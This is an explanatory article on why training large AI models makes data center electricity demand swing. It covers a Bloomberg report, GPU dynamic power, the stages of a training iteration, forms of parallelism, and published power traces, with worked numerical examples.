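# Why training AI models makes data center power demand swing

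## What was reported, and the quantities needed to understand it

AI data centers, which house the computers on which companies train and run AI models, have unusually uneven demand for electricity. While a large model is training, the power a site draws can drop and recover by tens of megawatts (millions of watts) every few seconds. The industry first noticed these swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came into service, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Engineers at chipmakers, cloud companies and universities have since published a good deal about them, and in August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the swings were wearing out equipment at the sites themselves.

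### The Bloomberg report

*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with over three dozen people who know the power business in Europe and the US, among them regulators, insurers, grid operators, data center developers and electricity suppliers. Almost all of them said the physical stresses on the sites were evident.

Two executives gave the most striking figures. Shannon Miller is founder and president of Mainspring Energy, which works on microgrids (small local power systems) for industrial and data center customers. Miller compared a gigawatt data center to all of Boston, if half the city's demand could disappear and return every few seconds. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, started Heron Power Electronics, which is developing equipment to manage power fluctuations for NVIDIA's next generation of servers. Baglino said that demand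 sometimes exceeds a site's design capacity by up to 50%, which means that a site built for 1 gigawatt could draw 1.5 gigawatts "for a split second". That figure depends heavily on what "design capacity" includes.

Malik gave no source for the statements about speed and cause: that as much power as a town or city consumes can appear and disappear within seconds; that training new models is the hardest case, because it makes all of a site's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) work in unison; and that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can power up and down "on a millisecond basis".

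Miller and Baglino both lead companies with something to sell to these sites. They may still be right, and their work probably shows them things that outsiders rarely see. But Malik printed no recording of any site's power, so readers can't check either figure against one. Malik was slightly wrong about an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Malik wrote that the alert required big data centers to address the risks and respond by August 3. NERC directed the alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), to the planners, owners and operators of the transmission grid. They had to report back by that date, but the alert didn't oblige them to take the actions it listed. NERC did name AI training as an example of the loads that concerned it, alongside cryptocurrency mining and traditional data center uses.

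### Power, energy and the size of a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. Its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a million and a gigawatt is a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, which is why household electricity bills use kilowatt-hours. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts New York City's summer peak at about 11,000 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site draws about an eleventh of that.

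A large swing in power can involve little energy. Suppose a site alternates evenly between 1 gigawatt and half a gigawatt, as in Miller's picture. Over an hour it uses 750 megawatt-hours, the same as it would at a steady 750 megawatts. If each dip lasts two seconds, the site uses about 280 kilowatt-hours less per dip than it would at full power, roughly what one large GPU uses in ten days. The swings are still a problem because supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment, not just on average over an hour. When demand drops by half a gigawatt, even for two seconds, the surplus power has to go somewhere.

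### From one GPU to a whole site

Manufacturers give each GPU a thermal design power (TDP), which is the most power it may draw on average over about a second and the amount of heat its cooling must be able to remove. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists a TDP of 700 watts for NVIDIA's H100, which appears in several of the published studies, and an idle draw of about 100 watts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, notes that data center GPUs may exceed their TDP for around 50 milliseconds as long as their average over a full second stays within it. TDPs are also rising, and S&P Global puts that of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPU at up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly double the previous generation's.

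A server is one computer, which in AI work holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a cluster is a set of racks connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. Meta published unusually complete numbers for one of its clusters in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). The cluster has 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, each with a power limit of up to 1,200 watts. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, which together can draw about 43 kilowatts. The racks fill five buildings of around 30 megawatts each, or about 150 megawatts in all, and Meta is building the site out as part of a 1-gigawatt cluster.

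At their highest setting of 1,200 watts each, the 83,000 GPUs draw about 100 megawatts, roughly two thirds of the site's power. The rest goes to other processors, storage, network equipment and cooling. This fits with the breakdown by Choukse and colleagues, in which GPUs account for more than half of the power that planners reserve for a server. When the GPUs change their power draw together, most of the site's power demand changes too.

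The same arithmetic gives the size of a swing. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on smoothing rack power, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while the GPUs exchange data, which is a drop from 700 watts per GPU to 140. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Each chip's power changes by 600 watts, but the draw from the grid changes by 667 watts per chip because the power supplies waste about a tenth of what they take in.

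By this estimate, Miller's half-gigawatt swing would require about 750,000 H100s to drop to idle at once, or fewer than 250,000 Rubin chips if their power fell by the same proportion. The very largest sites could in theory produce a swing of that size. It is about ten times what Google had observed by early 2025, when *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reported fluctuations in the tens of megawatts on the company's own training clusters.

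### What training does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, 405 billion of them in Meta's Llama 3.1, and training repeatedly corrects those numbers. The GPUs use the current numbers to make predictions about a small batch of data, such as passages of text, then calculate how far off the predictions were and which way each number should move to reduce the error. Each GPU handles a different part of the batch and arrives at somewhat different corrections, so the GPUs have to combine these before they update the model and start on the next batch. One such round is called a training iteration. According to Choukse and colleagues, a GPU can draw close to its TDP while it computes and fall close to its idle power while the GPUs exchange results. This rise and fall in power repeats with each iteration.

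### How long a change takes and how often it returns

The Bloomberg article does not distinguish between how long power takes to go from high to low and how long it is before that happens again. Within a few paragraphs, it uses "within seconds", "every few seconds" and "on a millisecond basis" as though they described the same thing. A light switch acts in an instant even if someone presses it only every ten seconds. Gan and Ranganathan distinguished the two times. On Google's clusters, they reported, the ramp could be almost instantaneous, and the pattern could repeat as often as every few seconds and last for weeks or months.

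A single GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but the power a whole building draws from the grid cannot change that fast. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents, explains that a server's power supply holds its input current for one to two cycles of the alternating current, so a whole facility takes at least roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp. "On a millisecond basis" is therefore accurate for the chips but somewhat too fast for the site. The difference hardly matters for a power plant, because 50 milliseconds is still close to instantaneous.

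The repeat time varies much more because it follows the length of a training iteration, which depends on the job. In data from a large production job on H100s, Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second), or cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. They say that swings generally repeat anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds. Cheerla cites a year of grid recordings by Dominion, a Virginia utility, which showed a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers had at first mistaken it for a stability problem. Xie and colleagues analyzed public power traces from single servers and found training steps that repeated every 10 to 13 seconds. In the rack trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the largest dips are about 22 seconds apart.

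Xie and colleagues also found that changes faster than a second accounted for under 1% of the variance in GPU power, where variance is a standard measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. This is mostly compatible with the millisecond claim. If an idealized load jumps instantly between two levels and spends five seconds at each, only about 4% of its variance lies at frequencies above one cycle per second, because the jumps take almost no time and the long stretches at each level account for most of the variance. The share in the real traces was even lower, probably because the power changes were less abrupt than a perfect jump or the sensors blurred them.

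The main cycle also contains faster ripples. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions variations of less than a millisecond within each phase of training, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) puts others at 5 to 30 hertz during the high-power part of the cycle. Both are modeling studies, and Cheerla cautions that nearly all simulation work on these oscillations relies on load profiles that are synthetic or derived from computer telemetry, so the ripple figures deserve less weight than the grid recordings. Slower swings come from interruptions such as checkpoints, when the cluster saves a copy of the training state. Uptime Institute describes power dropping steeply during these interruptions and shooting back up tens of seconds later.

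| Timescale | What happens | Length of a change, or time until it repeats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | One GPU's power shifts | Change | Cheerla |
| Milliseconds | GPUs go from near full power to near idle | Change | Jensen and colleagues |
| About 50 milliseconds | Fastest ramp of a whole facility | Change | Cheerla |
| 0.03 to 0.2 seconds | Ripple within the high-power part of an iteration | Repeat | *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* |
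| About a second to tens of seconds | The main swing, once per training iteration | Repeat | Choukse and colleagues |
| Every few minutes | Checkpoints, restarts and faults | Repeat, often irregular | Jensen and colleagues |
| Minutes to hours | Drift in the total power of an ordinary cloud data center | Change | Jensen and colleagues |

### Why ordinary data centers look steady

Servers have always drawn more power when requests come in and less when they stop, but the total for a conventional data center changes slowly. Jensen and colleagues point out that a cloud data center runs tens or hundreds of millions of jobs, each a tiny load, and that its scheduling software staggers their starts. Some servers speed up while others slow down, so most of the variation cancels before it reaches the site's connection to the grid. During training, the variation does not cancel. NVIDIA's *How New GB300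 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the power of a whole cluster as mirroring and amplifying the pattern of a single server.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, runs on the same kind of chip as training. In the traces that Xie and colleagues studied, the power draw of a single server doing inference rose and fell regularly, about once every 0.75 seconds. But Uptime Institute reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training at the scale of a facility, so a regular rise and fall inside each machine is apparently not enough to produce them.

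Electric kettles show the same effect. People in Britain boil water throughout the day, and the grid copes without trouble. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that when millions of viewers did it together at half-time in the England–Germany match at Euro 2020, the grid operator saw demand jump by about 1 gigawatt. Servers have always varied their power. To explain why the variation now reaches the whole site, we need to know what synchronizes a hundred thousand GPUs and why each GPU's power changes so much and so quickly.

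## Why a single GPU's power rises and falls with its work

An H100 GPU contains about 80 billion transistors, microscopic switches that represent ones and zeros as high and low voltages. Holding a one or a zero takes hardly any power, but changing one to the other takes a little energy each time because the chip has to charge or discharge wires and transistors. These changes use most of a busy GPU's power, so its power draw depends on how many happen each second.

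### The dynamic power relation

Engineers call the power that goes into switching dynamic power, and they estimate it with a short formula:

P = a · C · V² · f

Here C is the chip's capacitance, the total charge its wires and transistors store per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. The activity share, a, is the fraction of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average step. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and also raises the energy needed per unit of charge. In addition to dynamic power, the chip uses power through leakage, a current that seeps through transistors even when they are off and flows whether or not the chip has work to do.

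A hypothetical chip that draws about as much power as an H100 shows the effect of activity alone. It has a capacitance of 2 microfarads, a voltage of 0.8 volts and a clock of 2 gigahertz (2 billion steps per second). If everything on the chip switched at every step, it would draw 2,560 watts. During heavy computation a quarter of it switches, which takes 640 watts, and leakage adds 60 watts for a total of 700. When the chip runs out of data and the activity share falls to 2%, dynamic power drops to 51 watts and the total to 111, with the same voltage and clock.

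The power also drops very quickly, because arithmetic units can go from busy to idle within a few steps of the chip's clock, each lasting half a billionth of a second. A chip has no inertia comparable to that of a motor, which takes time to slow down, or an oven, which takes time to cool.

An experiment on the A100, the H100's predecessor, nearly isolates the effect of activity. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Bhalachandra and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication of the same size with fixed values and with random ones. The GPU did the same number of multiplications in both cases, but with random values it drew 67% more power on average, even though it ran about 4% slower. In the original paper, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), they hypothesized that random numbers cause more bits to flip.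 With fixed values, an arithmetic unit receives mostly the same bits at each step, so few of its transistors switch. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues found differences of up to 100 watts between constant and random data on newer GPUs and gave the same explanation.

### Three kinds of operation

How much of a GPU is switching depends mostly on what limits the speed of its work. Ardestani and colleagues classify the operations in large AI jobs as compute-bound, memory-bound or communication-bound, depending on whether that limit is arithmetic, the GPU's own memory or the network.

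Multiplying large matrices is the main compute-bound operation. GPUs do it on tensor cores, which are circuits built for it. When a GPU multiplies two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, it uses each number 16,384 times, so a modest flow of data keeps the arithmetic units busy. Power then rises to the chip's limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports an average peak of 696 watts in a stress test on H100s, which have a TDP of 700 watts. Ujeniya and colleagues set limits from 200 to 700 watts on H100s, and matrix multiplication used all the available power at every setting. *CompPow* (Aga and Ibrahim, 2026) reports that AMD's MI300X GPU had to lower its clock during matrix multiplication to stay within its TDP.

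A memory-bound operation does little arithmetic on each number, so the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time while data arrives from the memory chips beside the processor. Ujeniya and colleagues tested a loop that multiplies two long lists of numbers item by item and adds a third, performing two calculations for every 32 bytes it moves. At the memory speed they list for their H100s, 2.4 trillion bytes per second, that works out to about 0.2% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The H100 still drew around 350 watts, half its TDP. The memory used roughly 125 watts, and the processor used the rest to move data and run its clock.

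The H200 has much the same processor as the H100 but faster memory. It needed at least 550 watts to run the loop at full speed, and its memory used about 220 watts of that. An A100 needed just under 200 watts for a similar test in *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025). Switching from matrix multiplication to memory-bound work may therefore cut power by half or by only a fifth, depending on the GPU.

In communication-bound operations, the GPU exchanges data with other GPUs over a network that is much slower than its memory. Meta's training network carries 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU, about a twenty-fourth of the H100's memory bandwidth. Few new numbers reach the arithmetic units, so their transistors switch less.

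The MI300X GPU reports separate power figures for its compute dies, its input/output dies and its memory. Aga and Ibrahim used these figures to see where power went during an all-gather, in which each GPU collects data from all the others. The input/output dies and memory were busy, the compute dies were lightly loaded, and the GPU stayed below its power limit. When they capped the compute dies' clock speed during the transfer, the GPU used about 10% less energy and the transfer took only slightly longer.

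The power a GPU draws during a transfer also depends on the transfer's size. In *FinGraV* (2024), which also measured AMD GPUs, exchanges of 512 megabytes to a gigabyte drew more power than exchanges of 64 or 128 kilobytes, but less than matrix multiplication. A GPU's power will therefore fall less when it is moving a lot of data than when it is waiting for a message.

Choukse and colleagues point out that a GPU's power falls during communication because programs on the compute units end, not because a transfer starts. The MI300X measurements support them. When Aga and Ibrahim ran an all-gather at the same time as a matrix multiplication, the GPU drew more power than it did for either one alone. Communication adds to a GPU's power, and power dips only when the GPU has nothing left to compute during the transfer.

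### Which operations need the full power

An operator can set a GPU's power limit below its maximum, and the GPU then lowers its clock and voltage to stay within the limit. If an operation runs just as fast with less power, power was not limiting its speed.

Meta's engineers applied the test to the GB200 at limits between 800 and 1,200 watts, and only large matrix multiplications benefited from the full 1,200. Memory bandwidth was the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% lower at 800. The effect on matrix multiplication depended on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte of input. Lowering the limit slowed multiplications with an intensity above about 1,500, but made little difference to those below it, because they don't fully use the tensor cores. Two square matrices with one byte per number reach that threshold when they are roughly 1,500 wide. Ardestani and colleagues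 also describe communication as insensitive to power, though they give no curve for it.

| Operation on a GB200 | Effect of lowering the limit from 1,200 watts |
|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication (intensity above about 1,500) | Slower as the limit falls |
| Smaller matrix multiplication | Little change |
| Reading and writing memory | No change at 1,000 watts, 15% slower at 800 watts |
| Exchanging data with other GPUs | Typically not limited by power |

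In Meta's simulations, training as a whole slowed by 5% with a power limit of 1,000 watts and by 12% with a limit of 900. The formula gives similar numbers. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, dynamic power falls with the cube of clock speed, so cutting a GPU's power by a sixth, to 1,000 watts, would slow it by only about 6%, and cutting it to 900 watts would slow it by 9%. The simulated slowdown at 900 watts was larger, perhaps because memory bandwidth also starts to fall somewhere below 1,000 watts.

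Meta decided to run its GPUs below their maximum power because of these results. It first planned a limit of 960 watts per GPU and later raised it to 1,020, which made training 2% to 3% faster. So the upper level of the power swing at a real site depends partly on the operator's settings and may be lower than the chip's rating suggests.

### Why a waiting GPU still draws power

A GPU still draws power while it waits for data. Current leaks through its transistors, and its memory has to refresh its contents constantly or lose them. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) notes that the refresh covers the whole memory, whether or not it holds data. The clock usually keeps running fast too. On NVIDIA's data center GPUs, it idles at 210 to 345 megahertz when no program is loaded, but it jumps to its maximum as soon as one starts and stays there even if the program does nothing.

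For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for a month. In one job on an L40S, a smaller NVIDIA GPU, power stayed at around 110 watts during pauses of about ten seconds in which the chip did almost nothing. It fell to 35 watts only after the program ended.

Slowing the clock during each pause would save energy, but Lei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a GPU may take up to half a second to change its clock frequency. When they tested automatic slowdowns on GPUs answering users' requests, the GPUs used less energy but took substantially longer to answer. During training, a GPU needs to restart at full speed once its data arrives, because other GPUs may be waiting for it. This is why the made-up chip above kept its voltage and clock frequency when its work ran out.

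In the H100 test, the memory-bound loop drew about 350 watts when that much power was available, but it ran just as fast under a 200-watt limit. At the faster clock speed, as much as 150 watts had gone to processor activity that contributed nothing to the result.

Sources disagree about how far power falls during pauses in training. The earlier figures for an H100 range from close to idle up to 140 watts, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* acknowledges that GPUs draw more power in real communication phases than at true idle. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) report a much higher level between batches, often 60% to 70% of peak power, because clock speeds stay high.

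The measurement may not settle this question, because it came from a single desktop card, an RTX 4090, that was training a small model and had no other GPUs to wait for.

Their oscilloscope showed that card's current falling from 25–30 amps to nearly zero within milliseconds when training paused to save a checkpoint. A fast clock alone doesn't explain a draw of 60% to 70% either, since the L40S drew about a third of its 350-watt rating while waiting. The higher figure may well be right for brief gaps when a GPU is still busy with its memory. For longer waits on the network, the lower figures are more convincing because they describe data center GPUs in large training jobs.

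### High and low levels by generation

The table gives published power levels for recent NVIDIA data center GPUs. The B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200. Their figures come from *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) and *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by NVIDIA engineers.

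| GPU | Rated power | Under heavy load | Under lighter load or idle | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | Close to the rating | Just under 200 W, memory-bound | Li and Li; *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*; *GROMACS Unplugged* |
| H100 | 700 W | 696 W | About 350 W, memory-bound; about 140 W, communicating; 72.5 W, idle | Vercellino and colleagues; Ujeniya and colleagues; Jensen and colleagues |
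| H200 | 700 W | 700 W | At least 550 W, memory-bound | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 950–970 W | – | Narayanaswamy and colleagues; Zand and colleagues |
| B300 | 1,100 W | 1,045–1,067 W | 396–583 W, on work that suits the chip poorly | Zand and colleagues |

The GB200 version of Blackwell can draw up to 1,200 watts, and the coming Rubin GPU up to 2,300. Much of the added power goes to arithmetic units, which sit idle when the chip waits. According to the NVIDIA engineers' figures, the B200 has about two and a half times the tensor-core capacity of the H100 and draws 1.4 times the power. If the power draw of newer GPUs also falls to a fifth of its rated level while they communicate, the swing per GPU grows from 560 watts for an H100 to 960 for a GB200 and 1,840 for a Rubin.

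Making GPUs more efficient at idle would widen the gap between idle and busy power further. Lei and colleagues want future GPUs to draw power in proportion to the work they do, which would save much of the energy they now waste while waiting. But the power that today's GPUs draw at idle also makes their swings a little smaller, and a GPU that drew nothing while waiting would swing between zero and its full rated power.

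Replacing fans with liquid cooling also makes a server's total power fall by a larger percentage when its GPUs stop computing. Fans respond to temperature, which changes much more slowly than a GPU's power, so in an air-cooled server they draw nearly the same power through every peak and dip. Removing them doesn't increase the swing in watts, but it reduces the steady load around it. GPUs at 1,200 watts need liquid cooling, and in Meta's power budget for a GB200 rack, fans use only 289 watts out of about 53 kilowatts. Meta's buildings have no chilled-water supply, so separate cooling racks next to the servers use another 1,585 watts, or about 3%.

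## What happens to power during one training iteration

In every training iteration, a GPU does the same mix of matrix multiplication, memory-bound work and communication in nearly the same order, so its power draw follows nearly the same curve. Power stays close to the chip's limit while the GPU computes, dips briefly partway through, and usually falls furthest at the end, when the GPUs combine their results.

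### The stages in order

Each iteration starts with a batch of data, which ordinary processors read from storage, prepare and divide among the GPUs. For a language model, each GPU's share is small. A GPU that processes 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per iteration needs less than 100 kilobytes. The processors normally prepare the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one, so loading doesn't show up in the power curve. If storage or the processors can't keep up, the GPUs run out of work and their power falls. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) lists slow loading, slow preparation and uneven division of the work as causes of idle GPUs.

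In the forward pass, the GPU runs its data through the model layer by layer to produce predictions. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the data by a large matrix of numbers called parameters. If the whole model fits on one GPU, nothing needs to cross the network at this stage, and power rises to near the chip's limit. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of four-GPU servers about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. (Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of data and goes through the same stages.) In these traces, the forward pass is a short stretch of high power.

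In the backward pass, the GPU works through the layers from last to first to calculate gradients, the corrections to the parameters. A typical layer takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, because the GPU calculates both the layer's own gradients and the error to pass to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Wang and colleagues found that power also varies more during the backward pass.

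GPUs often repeat the two passes on several small portions of data, called micro-batches, and add up the gradients before exchanging them. Wang and colleagues' runs used four micro-batches by default, so the power curve for each iteration shows four pairs of passes followed by one exchange.

The exchange is an all-reduce, an operation that adds up or averages the gradients from all GPUs and gives every GPU the result. If four GPUs calculate that a parameter should change by 3, 5, 1 and 7, each ends up with the average, 4. In one common method, the GPUs form a ring and cut their gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each GPU passes pieces to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sums on. After one trip around the ring, every GPU holds one finished piece, and a second trip distributes the finished pieces to all. In total, each GPU sends about twice as much data as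 its gradients contain, however many GPUs take part.

An all-reduce takes only about one addition for each number that arrives, so the power of a GPU with nothing else to compute drops.

Finally, each GPU uses the combined gradients to update its parameters. Common methods also keep running averages of past gradients, so the GPU reads and writes several numbers for each parameter but calculates little. That makes the update memory-bound, and power is between the levels for computing and waiting. If an H100 reads and writes about 30 bytes per parameter, it needs roughly a tenth of a second to update 10 billion parameters, and less if the GPUs divide the work. Then the next forward pass begins and power jumps back up.

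### Dividing a model among GPUs

The sequence above assumes data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on different data. Large models don't fit on one GPU. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100. Engineers therefore also split the model itself across GPUs, and each way of splitting it makes GPUs wait at different moments.

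| Form of parallelism | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | When they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model | Gradients, once per iteration | Mostly at the end of the iteration |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within each layer | Briefly, many times in each pass |
| Pipeline | A block of consecutive layers | Results of one block, passed to the next | While the pipeline fills and drains |
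| Expert | Some of the model's "experts" | Tokens, sent to the right experts and back | Until the busiest expert finishes |

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialized sub-networks. A large job usually combines several forms of parallelism. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested many combinations on clusters of up to 64 GPUs. One arrangement for 32 GPUs ran two copies of the model side by side. Each copy took up 16 GPUs, with the layers split into four blocks and each layer sliced among four GPUs.

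Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections because a GPU can't start the next step until it has the others' partial results. When Go and colleagues put each GPU in a separate server, setups that relied on tensor parallelism spent more than ten times as long communicating as those that used only a pipeline. The waits are often too short to appear in power readings taken every tenth of a second, but they lower the average power of the compute phase.

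A pipeline creates longer gaps, which engineers call bubbles. Suppose a model has four stages and the batch consists of eight micro-batches. In the first time slot, only the first stage has anything to do. The second stage starts when it receives the first micro-batch, and the fourth has to wait three slots. At the end of the pass, the first stage runs out of work while the fourth still has three micro-batches to finish. The pass takes 11 slots, and each stage works in 8 of them and idles in 3, or 27% of the time. In general, with p stages and m micro-batches, the idle share is

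(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 64 micro-batches instead of eight, the share of time lost to pipeline bubbles falls to 4.5%. In a simple pipeline that empties after every iteration, the stages start and stop one after another, so the cluster's power rises and falls in steps instead of all at once.

The split between computation and communication depends heavily on the model. Go and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models spent most of their processing time on communication, while models without experts spent over half of it on computation. Large commercial clusters probably lose less time to communication, because the servers in the study had links of 100 gigabits per second and Meta's cluster has eight times that for each GPU.

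### Why some communication stays exposed

If 100,000 GPUs spend a quarter of each iteration waiting, the owner loses the work of 25,000 of them. Engineers therefore try to send data while the GPUs are still computing. They can do this during the backward pass, which finishes the gradients of the last layer first. The GPUs can start combining those while they calculate the gradients of earlier layers. If the transfers are timed well, most of the transfer time adds nothing to the length of the iteration.

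Communication that doesn't overlap with computation is called exposed communication, and Ardestani and colleagues name it as a cause of the large synchronized power swings in training. Some of it is hard to avoid because the gradients of the first layer become available only at the end of the backward pass, when no computation is left to overlap with their transfer. The next forward pass can't begin until the GPUs have the updated parameters. Choukse and colleagues write that even with overlap, most data-parallel jobs still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration.

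Overlap also fails when there is too much data to send. Go and colleagues tried it on a setup that spread the parameters, gradients and optimizer data across servers to save memory. A large share of the computation overlapped with communication, but the iteration took about as long as before because the network was the bottleneck. In other setups, computation slowed down because it competed with communication for the same parts of the chip. Some pipeline-heavy jobs ran slower overall, largely because the GPUs overheated and had to lower their clock speeds.

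Faster networks reduce the exposed communication time. NVIDIA's reference design for the GB200 gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between servers, and Meta redesigned its racks to double that.

### A worked example

The effect of these choices on power is easiest to see with numbers. Take a job on H100s with the following assumptions:

- Each GPU holds 10 billion parameters and processes 20,000 tokens per iteration.
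- Each parameter requires six calculations per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.
- The GPU sustains 400 trillion calculations per second, about 40% of its peak.
- Each gradient takes two bytes, and the network delivers 40 gigabytes per second in practice.
- The GPU draws 700 watts while computing and 140 watts while waiting.
- Loading the batch and updating the model take no time.

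The GPU does 1.2 quadrillion calculations in 3 seconds, with 1 second for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass. Its gradients total 20 gigabytes. An all-reduce sends about twice that, 40 gigabytes, in 1 second.

Without overlap, the iteration lasts 4 seconds. The duty cycle, which *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* defines as the active time divided by the length of the whole cycle, is 3/4, or 75%. Average power follows from the duty cycle D:

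average power = D × high power + (1 − D) × low power

This gives 0.75 × 700 + 0.25 × 140 = 560 watts.

If 60% of the all-reduce takes place during the backward pass, only 0.4 seconds remain exposed and the iteration shrinks to 3.4 seconds. The job then completes 18% more iterations per hour, the duty cycle rises to 88%, and average power rises to 634 watts. The other rows of the table each change one input from this case.

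| Case | Exposed communication | Iteration | Duty cycle | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% overlap | 0.4 s | 3.4 s | 88% | 634 W |
| No overlap | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 75% | 560 W |
| 90% overlap | 0.1 s | 3.1 s | 97% | 682 W |
| Half the network speed | 0.8 s | 3.8 s | 79% | 582 W |
| Twice as many tokens per GPU | 0.4 s | 6.4 s | 94% | 665 W |

Power drops by 560 watts per GPU in every row, which comes to 56 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. Overlapping more of the communication with computation makes the dips shorter but not shallower, and under these assumptions they disappear only if all of the communication is overlapped. A larger batch makes the dips less frequent but doesn't raise the power between them, because the GPU is already at its limit. Wang and colleagues likewise found that once power neared the hardware's limit in their runs, additional work mostly made the job take longer.

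The example also explains why adding GPUs to a job can lower the power each one draws. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports this for an image-recognition model and a weather model. As the number of GPUs grew, each GPU processed fewer samples per hour and its average power fell.

Real curves have less regular shapes than this one, and the low level of 140 watts is the least certain of the assumptions.

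### What measured traces look like

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, fine-tuned three models on a server with eight A100s and measured how far power fell. The smallest model, RoBERTa, took about a second per iteration. Power dipped slightly about half a second in, between the forward and backward passes, and more deeply at the end of each iteration, when all the GPUs synchronized.

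| Model | Parameters | Power at the end of an iteration, as a share of TDP | In watts, for a 400-watt A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 75% | 300 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50% | 200 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 20% | 80 |

GPU power fell to idle when training Flan-T5. With GPT-NeoX, it fell only to about the level of an A100 doing memory-bound work, so the GPUs may have been moving a lot of data then. The depth of the dip doesn't simply follow model size, since the largest of the three models had the middle value. Patel and colleagues used several training programs to cover different kinds of parallelism, and they note that how engineers divide the model and the data can change the pattern.

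Patel and colleagues compared their results with data from production clusters because eight GPUs in one server have very fast links and fine-tuning differs in some ways from full-scale training. Across whole rows of racks, power in a training cluster changed by up to 37.5% of the provisioned level within two seconds, compared with 9% in a cluster that served users' requests. GPUs accounted for about 60% of server power on average. If only the GPUs' power changed, a 37.5% swing would mean that it changed by roughly 60% of its high level, between the figures for GPT-NeoX and Flan-T5.

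*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) includes a similar recording from eight H100 servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud. Power dropped across the whole system at synchronization points. Individual servers' power also dipped during the compute phases, probably because they were waiting for intermediate results from other servers.

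Choukse and colleagues recorded the best-known trace, from a large production job on racks of DGX-H100s, NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. It shows power swinging as the GPUs switch between computing and communicating. They don't state the duty cycle, but we can estimate it roughly from their simulation of the same job with each GPU's power kept at or above 90% of TDP, which raised total energy use by 10.5%. If dips had taken up a large part of each cycle, filling them in would have taken much more energy. For a simplified curve that alternates between TDP and 20% of TDP, a 10.5% increase corresponds to a duty cycle of about 87%. Shallower dips would have to take up more of the time to produce the same increase, so the true duty cycle could be lower.

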